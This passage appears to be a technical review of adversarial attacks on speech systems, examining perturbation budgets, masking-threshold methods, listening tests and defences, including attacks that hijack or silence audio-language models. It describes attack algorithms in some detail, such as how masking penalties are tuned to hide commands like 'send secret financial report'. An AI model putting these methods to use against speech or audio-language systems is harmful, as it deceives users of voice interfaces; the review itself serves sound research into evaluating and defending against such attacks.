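The largest budgets come from work on audio-language models, which take in speech and reply in text. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses budgets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the floating-point scale, which allow peaks at −14, −10 and −6 dBFS. Six listeners answered the yes-or-no question "Does this audio sound like 'How's the weather today?'", and all their answers were yes.

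The question includes the sentence, so listeners only have to confirm it, and people often hear words in noisy speech more easily once they know what to expect. The test would have been stricter if the listeners had written down what they heard, or if some clips had contained a different sentence. Even then, it would have measured only intelligibility, since someone who heard the weather question through a loud hiss could truthfully say yes.

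The paper also reports scores for short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which a program computes by comparing how the strength of the clean and altered speech rises and falls over time. The average score was 0.70 at ε = 0.2, 0.65 at 0.3 and 0.59 at 0.5. The paper cites these scores as evidence that intelligibility is largely preserved. But identical recordings score 1, so scores this low suggest that the sound changed substantially. Neither measure supports a claim that perturbations within these budgets are inaudible, and at −14 dBFS or more they could easily be stronger than the speech.

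Chen and colleagues asked listeners about the speaker instead of the words, because their attack makes software mistake one person for another. Of the 161 people with valid answers, 54.6% thought that an original recording and an adversarial one of the same speaker came from the same person, compared with 53.7% for two unaltered recordings of one speaker. The attack therefore made little difference to their judgments, but listeners were unsure of the speaker even without it, so the question could have missed a considerable change in the sound. For only the adversarial examples that still worked after playback, 54.0% of the answers were that the speakers differed, compared with 42.2% for unaltered pairs.

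They also cite an ABX test of an earlier attack on speaker verification, in which listeners answered correctly 54% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some perturbations can go unnoticed even in a direct comparison. As with the loud recordings in Vadillo and Santana's test, the number of trials determines how small an audible difference this result can rule out.

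### Practice, contrast, headphones and volume

Practice makes perturbations easier to detect. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, listeners did about 3% better in the second half than in the first, a statistically significant gain. Both Qin and colleagues and Du and colleagues let listeners replay the clips, but a real victim might hear a recording only once. Tests with replays and direct comparisons may therefore overstate how often someone would notice an attack in daily life. They are still the right tests for a claim that a perturbation is inaudible, because that claim has to hold even for careful listeners.

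Whether listeners call a clip noisy depends partly on the other clips in the test. In Qin and colleagues' first study, listeners heard noise in 19% of clean recordings. The figure fell to 6% when the comparison was with the much noisier examples made for room playback. Qin and colleagues think the obvious noise in those examples made the clean recordings easier to recognise. A raw percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the control from the same test. Ettenhofer and colleagues placed the most revealing questions late in the survey to limit what listeners learned.

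Playback equipment also affects what listeners hear. Qin and colleagues asked everyone to wear headphones, which keep out some room noise. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey, 64% of listeners used headphones and the rest used loudspeakers, sometimes on a phone. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, and the room adds noise, so some listeners may have missed perturbations they would have heard over headphones. Most of these listeners were under 31 and in quiet surroundings, which would have helped them hear the perturbations.

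Playback volume is the largest unknown. Four of the studies ran online, where each listener chose the volume. Vadillo and Santana don't report a playback level. Each of their subjects heard recordings from only one loudness group, so those who heard the quiet recordings may have turned up the volume, making the perturbation louder too. This could explain some of the difference between the groups.

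The missing playback levels weaken negative results more than positive ones. A perturbation that people hear at a volume they chose themselves is audible in at least some ordinary listening, but one they don't hear might still be audible to someone playing the same file 10 dB louder.

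## Whether budgets chosen for images carry over to audio

The best-known L-infinity budget in work on images is 8/255. An 8-bit colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. Researchers who borrow the L-infinity norm from images may also borrow this budget, assuming that people could barely hear a change in a recording if they can barely see a change of the same size in a photograph.

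### Where image budgets come from

The earliest work on adversarial images measured perturbations by their L2 norm, and Schwarzer and colleagues note that researchers later often used the L-infinity norm instead. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for limiting each pixel separately. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output shouldn't depend on differences that small. Yet Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can fool a classifier without changing the image's 8-bit brightness values.

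Even among images, the budget depends on the material. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) used a larger budget of eight levels for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, and this became the usual budget for that collection. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the paper used 0.3 of the full pixel range, almost ten times as much. White digits on a black background stay legible under changes that would spoil a small photograph.

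The image budgets were meant to keep the content of the picture the same for a person, so that any change in the model's answer would count as a mistake. They were also meant to give researchers a common set of allowed changes for comparing attacks and defences fairly. A shared limit can help with comparisons in audio too, even if listeners hear every perturbation, provided everyone uses the same recordings and the same scale. Separate evidence is needed to claim that listeners won't notice the perturbations.

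### What 8/255 could mean on a waveform

Pixel values start at zero, so 8/255 of the maximum is also 8/255 of the range. Audio samples run from −1 to 1, so 8/255 of the range is twice 8/255 of the maximum. The audio budget could also be set at eight steps of the audio format, since 8/255 is eight steps in an 8-bit image.

| Reading of "8/255" | Largest change to a sample | Peak limit in dBFS | Lowest possible SNR, speech RMS 0.05 |
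|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 of full scale | 0.031 (1,028 steps) | −30 | 4 dB |
| 8/255 of the range from −1 to 1 | 0.063 (2,056 steps) | −24 | −2 dB |
| Eight 16-bit steps | 0.00024 (8 steps) | −72 | 46 dB |

The readings span 48 dB. The middle row follows ordinary practice with images, where researchers who rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 have to double ε to keep the limit at eight levels. Someone who adapts such code for audio could reasonably do the same, while someone else could use 8/255 and get half the amplitude, and both could report that they used "the standard budget".

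The last row comes closest to the argument about precision. A 16-bit file discards changes smaller than half a step, and half a step is also roughly the limit needed to guarantee inaudibility at an ordinary volume. The reasoning that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to images therefore works quite well for audio, but it supports a budget about 2,000 times smaller than 8/255 of full scale.

### The argument for transfer

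The argument that an image budget will also work for audio needs three premises:

1. People can't see a perturbation of an image if its largest change is small, for example 8/255.
2. The same fraction of the range is an equally small change in audio.
3. People perceive changes to samples much as they perceive changes to pixels.

Carlini and Wagner measured perturbations by their peak amplitude because that was usual for images, writing, "We follow this convention for our audio attacks." They did not adopt the numerical budgets used for images.

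Neekhara and colleagues later cited both the image research and Carlini and Wagner's audio paper for this convention, and *WaveGuard*, by Hussain and colleagues, cited both of those audio papers. None of the three audio papers tests whether the peak predicts what listeners hear. Neekhara and colleagues also adapted an algorithm for universal perturbations of images, and they describe both those perturbations and their own perturbations of speech as "quasi-imperceptible".

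A year after Carlini and Wagner's paper, Qin, Carlini and colleagues rejected the idea that budgets chosen for images carry over to audio. They wrote that minimising the distortion of an image yields a picture that looks the same as the original, but "on audio, this is not the case". They cited earlier work by Schönherr and colleagues on hiding perturbations under speech, and their own listening test supported the same conclusion.

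### Small changes to images are not always invisible

An image budget of eight levels allows some changes that are easy to see. On an ordinary screen, two flat grey patches that differ by eight levels have a visible edge between them. An attacker who brightened one half of a clear sky by eight levels and darkened the other half would stay within the budget and leave an obvious line. The same eight levels scattered at random over foliage would be hard to find. The best case for the first premise is that image classifiers are very fragile, so an attacker often needs far less than eight levels, and the result looks identical to the original. But this describes only the smallest perturbation that works, and the budget also allows much larger ones.

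The budget also excludes changes that no one would mind. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by nearly the whole range, though the picture looks the same. Similarly, a short delay produces a large perturbation of a recording without any audible noise. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness under Lp norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that there had been "some debate" about the measures for images before most researchers settled on them.

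It is still reasonable to use 8/255 for photographs, because typical attacks within that budget are hard to see. That doesn't show whether listeners can hear typical attacks on speech within a given budget, which would have to be tested separately.

### Pictures fill their range and speech does not

Speech normally occupies little of the available amplitude range, which weakens the premise that equal fractions of the range are equally small in images and audio. The premise has some appeal because both formats have a fixed range, and both a screen and a loudspeaker have a maximum output.

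Suppose the pixel values of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, have an RMS deviation of 0.25 from their mean. Changing every pixel by 8/255, up or down, adds a perturbation 18 dB weaker than the picture's own variation. If speech has an RMS level of 0.05, changing every sample by 8/255 of full scale adds a perturbation only 4 dB weaker than the speech. Relative to the signal, the speech perturbation has 25 times the power of the image perturbation.

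Raising the volume of each recording until its highest peak reaches full scale would only partly repair the comparison. If the peak is ten times the RMS level, as it easily can be in speech, the RMS level becomes 0.1 and the gap grows to 10 dB, which is still 8 dB less than for the photograph. That figure is an average over the recording, and the gap is smaller during pauses.

Standard file formats suggest that the image and audio ranges aren't comparable. For ordinary photographs, 256 levels are usually enough to make the rounding invisible. Rounding speech to 256 levels produces an error with an RMS level of about 0.0023, slightly above that of steady noise at ±0.002, which is audible as a hiss in pauses. Audio files commonly have 65,536 levels because listeners notice much smaller errors, relative to full scale, than viewers do in photographs.

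### No one hears a single sample

Audio samples are more like pixels than they first appear, since both are raw numbers that a sensor records and a device reproduces. Vision also has masking, as grain is harder to see in foliage than in a clear sky. If a uniform limit on pixels is useful despite masking, then masking alone doesn't show that a uniform limit on samples is useless.

However, a viewer can look straight at a single pixel, while an audio sample lasts 1/16,000 of a second and what a listener hears depends on the pattern formed by thousands of samples. A 3 kHz tone can therefore be plainly audible in a pause when a 50 Hz hum with the same peak is inaudible. The peak of a perturbation doesn't describe this pattern, which determines whether a listener hears it. The eye is also more sensitive to some patterns than to others, so the contrast between the senses isn't absolute.

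Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Hearing the Unspoken* that the ear responds to energy, not the magnitude of individual samples, so a perturbation within a small norm bound can be clearly audible while a larger one is masked. They therefore require an SNR of at least 20 dB over the stretch of speech they attack.

Their criticism of norm bounds in general is too broad, because an SNR limit is itself a limit on the L2 norm, scaled to the level of the speech. The scaling is an improvement because quieter recordings get smaller perturbations. But SNR, like peak amplitude, doesn't account for frequency, and a 20 dB limit isn't especially strict. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, it allows a perturbation with an RMS level of 0.005, which is 8 dB above the highest RMS level possible under a peak budget of 0.002.

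### Budgets that audio researchers have used

The next table puts published budgets on one scale. "Fitted" means that the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each recording.

| Work | Published budget | Peak limit in dBFS | Task and type of perturbation | Authors' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | None fixed; average peak about 415 steps | About −38 | Chosen sentences; fitted | "Nearly inaudible" |
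| Neekhara and colleagues | 100 to 400 steps | −50 to −38 | Garbled transcripts; universal | "Quasi-imperceptible" |
| Hussain and colleagues, *WaveGuard* | 500, 1,000 and 4,000 steps | −36, −30 and −18 | Chosen sentences that also evade a detector; fitted | "Fairly perceptible" at 500 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.002, 0.05 and 0.1 | −54, −26 and −20 | False speaker identity; fitted | "Reasonably human-imperceptible" |
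| Du and colleagues | 800, probably in steps | −32 | Wrong command word; fitted | Stealthy |
| Raina and colleagues | 0.02 | −34 | Empty transcript; universal, placed before the speech | Imperceptible enough not to seem suspicious |
| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | −14, −10 and −6 | Control of audio-language models; added to speech | Speech largely intelligible |
| *SOUNDBREAK* | 0.3 to 1.0, before normalisation | −10 to 0 | Errors in models that combine sound, video and text; added to the audio | Normalisation keeps the relative level |

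Carlini and Wagner's entry is an estimate. Hussain and colleagues tested *WaveGuard* on the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had done, and found that a peak of 500 steps averaged −29.4 dB relative to the speech. If the recordings are the same, Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB corresponds to about 415 steps. *WaveGuard* gives Carlini and Wagner's maximum as 100 steps, which would be about −43 dB on these recordings, 12 dB below the average they reported. It is safer to take a budget from the original paper where possible.

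The descriptions don't follow the numbers closely. Average peaks of about 415 steps are called "nearly inaudible" and a budget of 400 "quasi-imperceptible", but 500 is "fairly perceptible". These values lie within 2 dB of one another, a difference that would seldom make an inaudible hiss obvious. Neekhara and Hussain led both the paper that chose 400, which presents an attack, and the later paper that chose 500, which presents a defence. The labels may partly reflect these different aims, since an attack is more impressive if listeners don't notice it, and a defence is more impressive if attackers need audible noise to beat it.

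A budget of 8/255 looks large on this scale. It equals 1,028 steps if it is a fraction of full scale, almost the same as the 1,000-step budget that Hussain and colleagues include among those "significantly more audible to the human ear". If it is a fraction of the whole range, it equals 2,056 steps, which is close to the average peak at which the attack finally broke one of the two strongest defences they tested.

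Chen and colleagues tried seven budgets from 0.001 to 0.05 and chose 0.002 as a compromise between success rate, speed and distortion. For attacks on systems they hadn't used to craft the perturbation, they raised it to 0.05. At that level, Microsoft's speaker-verification service rejected 190 of 200 adversarial recordings with the message "error, too noisy". Those recordings had an average SNR of 8.8 dB, compared with 11.5 dB for the ten on which the service made a decision. Their claim of imperceptibility makes more sense given how they defined it: they wanted the recording to sound natural, but considered it more important that it still sound like the same speaker.

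Raina and colleagues also use the word in a special sense. They chose 0.02 because the segment's power, when plotted, was below that of typical speech, and they argued that a listener has little time to notice a segment lasting 0.64 seconds. They also expected it to sound like static. If speech with an RMS level of 0.05 plays at 65 dB SPL, noise that stays at ±0.02 reaches 57 dB SPL, and no speech plays over the segment to mask it. A listener would hear the noise but might take it for a bad connection.

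### Whether the difficulty of the attack matters more

Schwarzer and colleagues offer a different explanation of why norm bounds seem to work in some audio studies and fail in others. They observe that the listening tests in which norm-bounded perturbations went unnoticed involved speaker verification, untargeted transcription errors, or the replacement of single words. The bounds were inadequate when attackers wanted a speech recogniser to output a whole chosen sentence. Attackers then turned to masking, but listeners could still hear many of those perturbations. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore suggest that the difficulty of the attack may matter more than the quality of the perceptual measure.

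The difficulty of an attack probably affects how large a budget it needs. An untargeted attack can use whichever error is easiest to cause, and an attack on an image classifier usually has to change only one label. A sentence-level attack needs suitable outputs throughout the recording, and Carlini and Wagner's recogniser produced 50 sets of letter probabilities a second, or 250 for a five-second clip. Hussain and colleagues draw the same contrast between images and speech to explain why simple input transformations protected their speech recogniser better than such transformations protect image classifiers. A budget that is ample for attacking an image classifier may therefore be tight for a sentence-level attack, whether or not listeners can hear the perturbation.

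Several results show the required peak rising with the task while the measure stays the same:

- Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for text at the highest possible density peaked, on average, at least 27 dB higher than those that silenced a transcript.
- To make their two strongest defences no better than guesswork, Hussain and colleagues needed average peaks of 2,167 and 2,461 steps, 29 to 30 dB above the 81 that were enough against an undefended recogniser.
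- Neekhara and colleagues garbled 72% of recordings with a budget of 150 steps on the model they had used to build the perturbation. On a model of a different design, even 400 steps garbled only 63%.

An attacker can also use a longer perturbation when the task is harder. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, applied the method of Raina and colleagues to models that combine a speech encoder with a large language model. A segment of 0.64 seconds, enough to silence Whisper, never silenced the model Qwen2-Audio. A segment of 1.6 seconds silenced it for about 95% of recordings, and one of 3.2 seconds for nearly all. A peak limit doesn't restrict length, but a listener might notice the extra length, so the argument that a segment is too short to attract attention is much weaker at 3.2 seconds.

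The recording and the attacker's knowledge also affect how difficult an attack is. Carlini and Wagner found longer recordings easier to turn into a given sentence, perhaps because the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that nearly fit. Xie and colleagues attacked live speech, where the attacker has to act before hearing the words, so they used a language model to predict what the speaker would say next. With the SNR limit fixed at 20 dB, their strongest attack raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%, roughly three times the damage of the best earlier attack of this kind.

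Audio attacks are not always harder than image attacks. Schwarzer and colleagues used perturbations they describe as imperceptible to make four models that remove background noise from speech produce unintelligible output. Earlier attacks on image denoisers had at most produced slightly noisy pictures. So no fixed rule converts the budget an attacker needs for images into the one needed for audio.

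### What would separate the two explanations

The two explanations address different questions. The difficulty of an attack helps determine how strong a perturbation the attacker needs, while the choice of measure determines how well a limit on that perturbation predicts what listeners will hear. If easy attacks go unnoticed because they need only tiny perturbations, that is no evidence that listeners would miss a perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255.

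Vadillo and Santana's listeners heard universal perturbations far more reliably in quiet recordings than in loud ones, even with the same kind of attack and the same limit on the perturbation. The difficulty of the task alone can't explain this difference. The task was also fairly easy by the standards of Schwarzer and colleagues, since it involved single voice commands, although a universal perturbation is harder to make than one fitted to a single recording.

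Qin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing both explanations. With the task held constant, replacing the peak limit with a masking constraint reduced reports of noise almost to the level for clean audio, so the measure matters. Difficulty matters too, because most of the benefit of masking disappeared when the perturbation also had to survive simulated rooms, and listeners usually reported noise again. But the experiment tested only this kind of difficulty, and didn't compare an untargeted error, a single word and a whole sentence.

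A better test would use the same recordings and the same recogniser for all three tasks. For each task, researchers would look for the weakest perturbation that achieves the same success rate under a peak limit, an SNR limit and a masking constraint. Listeners would then compare the results with the originals in ABX trials at a known volume. If audibility depends mainly on the difficulty of the task, detection should rise from the untargeted error to the sentence, with little difference between constraints on any one task. If it depends mainly on which constraint is used, the masked perturbations should be harder to detect than the peak-limited ones even on the easiest task.

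The same test could check the image budget. Researchers would let the perturbation for every task use the whole budget of 8/255 of full scale, even for easy tasks that need much less. They would also test speech with random noise at the same peak and RMS level. Comparing the results would show how much of the audibility comes from the budget and how much from the way the attack uses it.

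## Constraints based on hearing instead of peak amplitude

A masking threshold replaces the single number ε with a separate limit for each moment and frequency, calculated from the recording. Encoders for audio formats such as MP3 use it to estimate how much rounding error a piece of music will mask, and an attacker can use the same calculation to estimate this for a perturbation in each part of the speech.

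### Computing the threshold

Qin and colleagues first cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the previous one. At 16 kHz, a window lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one starts every 32. A short-time Fourier transform splits each window into 1,025 frequency bins, about 8 Hz apart. If s(k) is the transform in bin k and N is the window length, the power in that bin in decibels is

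p(k) = 10·log10|s(k)/N|².

The file doesn't determine the playback volume, so the model uses an assumed one. It sets the loudest bin to 96 dB and shifts every other bin, and the perturbation, by the same number of decibels. As printed, the formula uses the loudest bin in each window, which would raise even the faint background of a pause to 96 dB. Schönherr and colleagues avoid this by using the loudest bin in the whole recording, which they set to 95 dB.

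The next step picks out the maskers, the components that hide other sounds. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, exceed the threshold in quiet and be the loudest bin within half a critical band. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which is cautious because tones hide less than noise does.

Each masker then gets its own threshold curve. At the masker's frequency, the curve lies 6.025 + 0.275b dB below the masker's level, where b is the masker's position on the Bark scale, which counts critical bands. The curve falls by 27 dB per band towards lower frequencies. It falls more slowly towards higher frequencies if the masker's level L is above 40 dB, by 27 − 0.37·(L − 40) dB per band. The table applies these formulas to a masker at 1,000 Hz.

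| Where the threshold applies | Masker at 60 dB | Masker at 96 dB |
|---|---|---|
| At the masker's frequency | 52 dB | 88 dB |
| One critical band lower | 25 dB | 61 dB |
| One critical band higher | 32 dB | 81 dB |
| Two critical bands higher | 12 dB | 75 dB |

Finally, the model adds the powers of all these curves and of the threshold in quiet. Its formula for that threshold gives 3.4 dB at 1,000 Hz and −4.9 dB at 3,150 Hz, both about 1 dB above the ISO values.

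The result depends on the assumed playback volume. Making the masker 36 dB louder raises the masking threshold two frequency bands above it by 63 dB. If a listener plays the speech at an ordinary 65 dB SPL, its strongest components will be well below 96 dB and will hide less of the sound at higher frequencies than the model predicts. The assumption has the opposite effect in pauses, where the model overestimates how loud a faint perturbation is.

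Another weakness is that a perturbation can meet the limit in every bin and still be audible, because the model checks each bin separately while the ear adds up the power in a critical band. Around 1,000 Hz, a critical band contains about 20 bins. If an attacker filled all the bins around a 60 dB tone exactly to the threshold, the total noise would be about as strong as the tone. By Painter and Spanias's figures, that is roughly 20 dB or more above what the tone could hide.

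### From a threshold to a penalty

Qin and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that the attack minimises. With θ(k) as the threshold and p̄(k) as the shifted level of the perturbation, the penalty is the average over all bins of

max{p̄(k) − θ(k), 0}.

If the threshold is 60 dB, a perturbation at 50 dB adds nothing to the penalty and one at 63 dB adds 3. This is called a hinge loss because it is flat up to a limit and then rises. The attack minimises the recogniser's loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight α, so the perturbation can still contain audible components if they reduce the recogniser's loss enough.

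Qin and colleagues removed the logarithms from the version they ran to keep the optimisation stable, so the penalty measures excess power instead of excess decibels. Exceeding a 60 dB threshold by 3 dB then adds 10,000 times as much to the penalty as exceeding a 20 dB threshold by 3 dB, though a listener might hear both. The penalty therefore pushes the optimisation strongly to remove excesses under loud speech, but only very weakly to remove small ones in quiet passages.

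### Why the attack still needs ε

For the first 1,000 rounds, the attack uses an ordinary L-infinity budget, ε. During these rounds α is zero, and the attacker takes sign steps and clips the perturbation to ε. The budget starts at 2,000, which is 0.061 of full scale if the unit is a 16-bit step. Every ten rounds, the program checks whether the recogniser returns the target text. If so, the program lowers ε to 80% of its current value or 80% of the perturbation's peak, whichever is smaller.

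For the remaining 4,000 rounds, the program drops the budget and uses only the masking penalty. It starts α at 0.05. Every 20 rounds it raises α by a fifth if the attack is working, and every 50 rounds it lowers α by a fifth if the attack is failing. The peak may grow during this stage, for example if the attack moves energy from a pause into a loud vowel.

Qin and colleagues introduced the first stage because they found it difficult to minimise the masking penalty directly with no limit on the perturbation's size. A large perturbation exceeds the masking threshold in many places, and the attack has to reduce all these excesses without losing the target text, whereas a small one needs much less correction. The limit ε helps the search find a good starting point but does not restrict the peak of the finished example.

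### Other ways to use a threshold

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical method for finding the most likely words. They multiply the gradient in each frequency bin by a factor, instead of adding a penalty. The factor shrinks as the perturbation nears its limit and is zero beyond it. The limit is the MP3 masking threshold plus a tolerance λ. The next table gives their results for speech after 500 rounds.

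| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the target text | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No masking limit | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

A lower error rate means a more successful attack, and inserted words can push the rate above 100%. Even with no tolerance, the perturbation somewhat exceeded the hearing threshold, partly because changing one bin also affects its neighbours. Schönherr and colleagues chose a tolerance of 20 dB as a good compromise, although it allows 100 times the power of the threshold.

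They also made the attack easier by timing each sound of the target text to fit the existing speech as well as possible. With λ at 20 dB, this cut the error rate from 64% to 36%. It also cut the average excess from 7.0 to 5.5 dB, making the perturbations less noticeable by this measure.

*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* multiplies the perturbation's energy in each bin by 10^(−0.06t), where t is the masking threshold in decibels, and adds the total to the loss, so the penalty has no sharp cutoff. Energy in a bin with a 60 dB threshold adds about 1/250 as much to the loss as the same energy in a bin with a 20 dB threshold. The weights can be converted once into a calculation on the waveform, which avoids the instability that Qin and colleagues had to work around.

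The method also keeps an L2 limit on the perturbation, with ε set to 1,000. The paper gives the valid range of samples as −1 to 1. On that scale, even a five-second perturbation that alternates between −1 and 1 has an L2 norm of only 283, so the limit had no effect on clips of that length unless the code used another scale.

Schwarzer and colleagues use the strictest version in their attack on speech denoisers. After each gradient step, they compute the perturbation's spectrum and lower every bin that exceeds its threshold to that threshold, without changing its phase. A bin that is 6 dB too strong has its amplitude halved. This resembles clipping to the budget, but with a different limit for each bin. The projection is only approximate, because the windows overlap and the nearest allowed spectrum may not correspond to the nearest allowed waveform.

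Schwarzer and colleagues also account for masking before and after loud sounds. In their model, masking after a sound decays at a rate of 0.02 per millisecond and ends at 100 milliseconds, while masking before a sound decays eight times as fast and ends at 20 milliseconds. The limit for each bin is the highest of its three thresholds. The 20-millisecond window before a sound is generous compared with the 1 to 2 milliseconds of significant masking that Painter and Spanias report. However, Schwarzer and colleagues then lower all the thresholds by 12 dB, which reduces the allowed power by a factor of about 16, because listeners in earlier studies could still hear masked perturbations.

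| Attack | How the threshold acts | Limit relative to the threshold | Additional norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Penalty on any excess | At the threshold, but not enforced | L-infinity, first stage only |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Scales the gradient | 20 dB above in the preferred setting | None |
| *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* | Weights the energy in each bin | No sharp limit | L2 |
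| Schwarzer and colleagues | Caps each bin | 12 dB below | None |

The limits in the table differ by up to 32 dB, about the same as the difference between peak budgets of 0.002 and 0.08. The comparison between limits is approximate because the underlying thresholds also differ slightly. Still, a reader who knows only that an attack "uses a masking threshold" has little idea of how much perturbation it permits.

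### Whether the results sound better

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests over headphones in a soundproofed room. In one, 22 people typed the words they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for original recordings and 12.61% for adversarial ones, and nobody understood the hidden command. Transcription tests like this one measure only intelligibility.

In the other test, 30 people rated several versions of a recording from 0 to 100, with the original labelled for reference and also hidden among the versions. Masked examples scored significantly higher than examples made without thresholds, so the hearing model helped. But listeners almost always gave the hidden original 100 and normally rated it above the masked examples, which means they could usually hear a difference. The main exception was one recording of birdsong, whose masked versions often scored over 80, close to the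 original.

The test excluded three people who often failed to recognise the original or the worst version. This standard rule keeps attentive listeners and probably makes differences easier to detect. Tightening λ from 40 to 0 dB produced a significant improvement, but the difference between 20 and 0 dB was too small for the test to establish. Stricter limits also required more rounds, each of which could add noise.

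Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond L_p clipping* that attackers shouldn't clip audio perturbations. Clipping flattens the waveform's crests, which can create new frequencies called harmonics, and it doesn't account for the ear being more sensitive to some frequencies than others. They prefer equalisation, which adjusts the strength of each frequency separately. Their attack takes the sign of the gradient, sets the strength of each frequency in that signal to the masking threshold, converts the result back to a waveform and adds it to the recording.

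The argument about sensitivity is sound, but the claim that clipped perturbations will always be more noticeable is too strong, since a small enough ε makes any perturbation inaudible. The harmonics also matter less if the perturbation already resembles noise. The equalised attack doesn't guarantee inaudibility either, because its algorithm, as printed, applies the threshold to each addition but not to the running total. Two identical additions at the threshold would together exceed it by 6 dB. A scaling factor between 0 and 1, also written ε, can make the additions smaller.

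To test the method, Abdullah and colleagues asked 100 people to compare six pairs of adversarial recordings. Each pair had an equalised version made with their attack and a version made with Carlini and Wagner's. For each pair, 83% to 97% of participants judged Carlini and Wagner's version noisier, and at most 10% chose the equalised one. This is strong evidence that the equalised versions sounded better than Carlini and Wagner's. Participants didn't compare them with clean audio, so the test can't show whether the perturbations were inaudible.

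*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* evaluates its attack with PESQ instead of listeners. PESQ is a program developed for telephone networks and speech codecs that compares altered speech with the original and rates its quality from 0.5 to 4.5. Over 100 recordings, the perceptual weighting raised the average PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0 while lowering the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the predicted quality improved even though the perturbation had about 2.4 times the power. That agrees with the listening tests of masked attacks, but PESQ and the attack both rely on models of hearing and may share their errors. The paper takes a score near 4.5 to mean that a listener would hear no difference, but establishing that would require an ABX test.

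### Masking in simulated rooms

Masking is much less effective when the perturbation also has to work despite echoes. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random room configurations to train the attack and another 100 to test it. Carlini and Wagner's examples failed every test, as did masked examples made without the room configurations. Examples trained on the room configurations with a peak limit succeeded 63% of the time, and adding the masking penalty lowered this to 50%.

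In return, the noise became somewhat less noticeable, but listeners still reported it in 83% of their answers. For about a fifth of the examples built for the rooms, the attack couldn't reduce the noise without losing its robustness.

The likely reason is that echoes require a stronger perturbation, while the original speech masks no more noise than before. Since the masking term is only a penalty, the attack can keep audible noise if that helps produce the target text. Qin and colleagues also calculate the masking threshold from the recording without echoes, arguing that the room changes the speech and the perturbation in nearly the same way. This approximation is most accurate when the echoes are short compared with the 128-millisecond window.

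Schwarzer and colleagues enforced the threshold after adding the echoes, so the perturbation had to stay within the limit in its reverberated form. To make this work, they lowered the thresholds by 6 dB instead of 12, and a slight crackling was sometimes audible in the speech. Their attack still disabled three of the four denoisers, but the task was easier because the attacker knew the exact room and only had to garble the output.

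Both groups simulated the rooms. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* includes real playback, but in an anechoic chamber, which is built to absorb echoes. When the speech and perturbation came from separate loudspeakers and a language model corrected the recogniser's output, the recogniser returned the exact target in three of four trials. The paper reports no listening test of these recordings.

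### Removing what people cannot hear

If an attack hides in sounds that people can't hear, a recogniser could delete those sounds before processing the speech. Schönherr and colleagues tested a simple version of this defence by compressing their adversarial examples as MP3 files. Compression distorted the target text but didn't restore the original text. They predicted that retraining the recogniser on compressed audio would move its weakness into the audible range without eliminating it.

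Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, retrained Kaldi on audio after removing all frequency components below the masking threshold or outside 200–7,000 Hz. A margin Φ raises the threshold, so a larger Φ removes more of the signal. The original masked attack then failed completely because the filter removed the components it relied on.

They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The attacker tried to get 50 recordings transcribed as "send secret financial report", using four step sizes and keeping the least noisy success for each recording. The table gives the average SNR over 16-millisecond segments, counting only successful examples.

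| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | – |

Removing only what is inaudible according to the model (Φ = 0) prevented no attacks, but the perturbations had to be about 5 dB stronger than in the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi. More aggressive filtering had a much larger effect. The paper's headline figure of 24.33 dB of added noise is a poor guide to the milder settings, because it is the difference between 8.71 dB for that masked attack and −15.62 dB at Φ = 12, where only two attacks succeeded.

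The stronger protection also made the recogniser less accurate on ordinary speech. Its word error rate was 5.9% without filtering, 6.1% at Φ = 0 and 7.8% at Φ = 14. When Eisenhofer and colleagues fed filtered audio to an ordinary Kaldi model, the rate rose to 8.7%, which suggests the model had been using components people can't hear. Retraining removed most of that dependence.

In an online listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of examples. The attacks on the filtered recogniser were easy to distinguish both from unaltered audio and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi. For speech, the type of recording explained 82% of the variation in ratings, and accounting for the listener's playback device explained almost no more of it. This is good evidence that the defence can force an attacker to make audible changes, but it doesn't establish that someone who hears the noise will suspect an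 attack.

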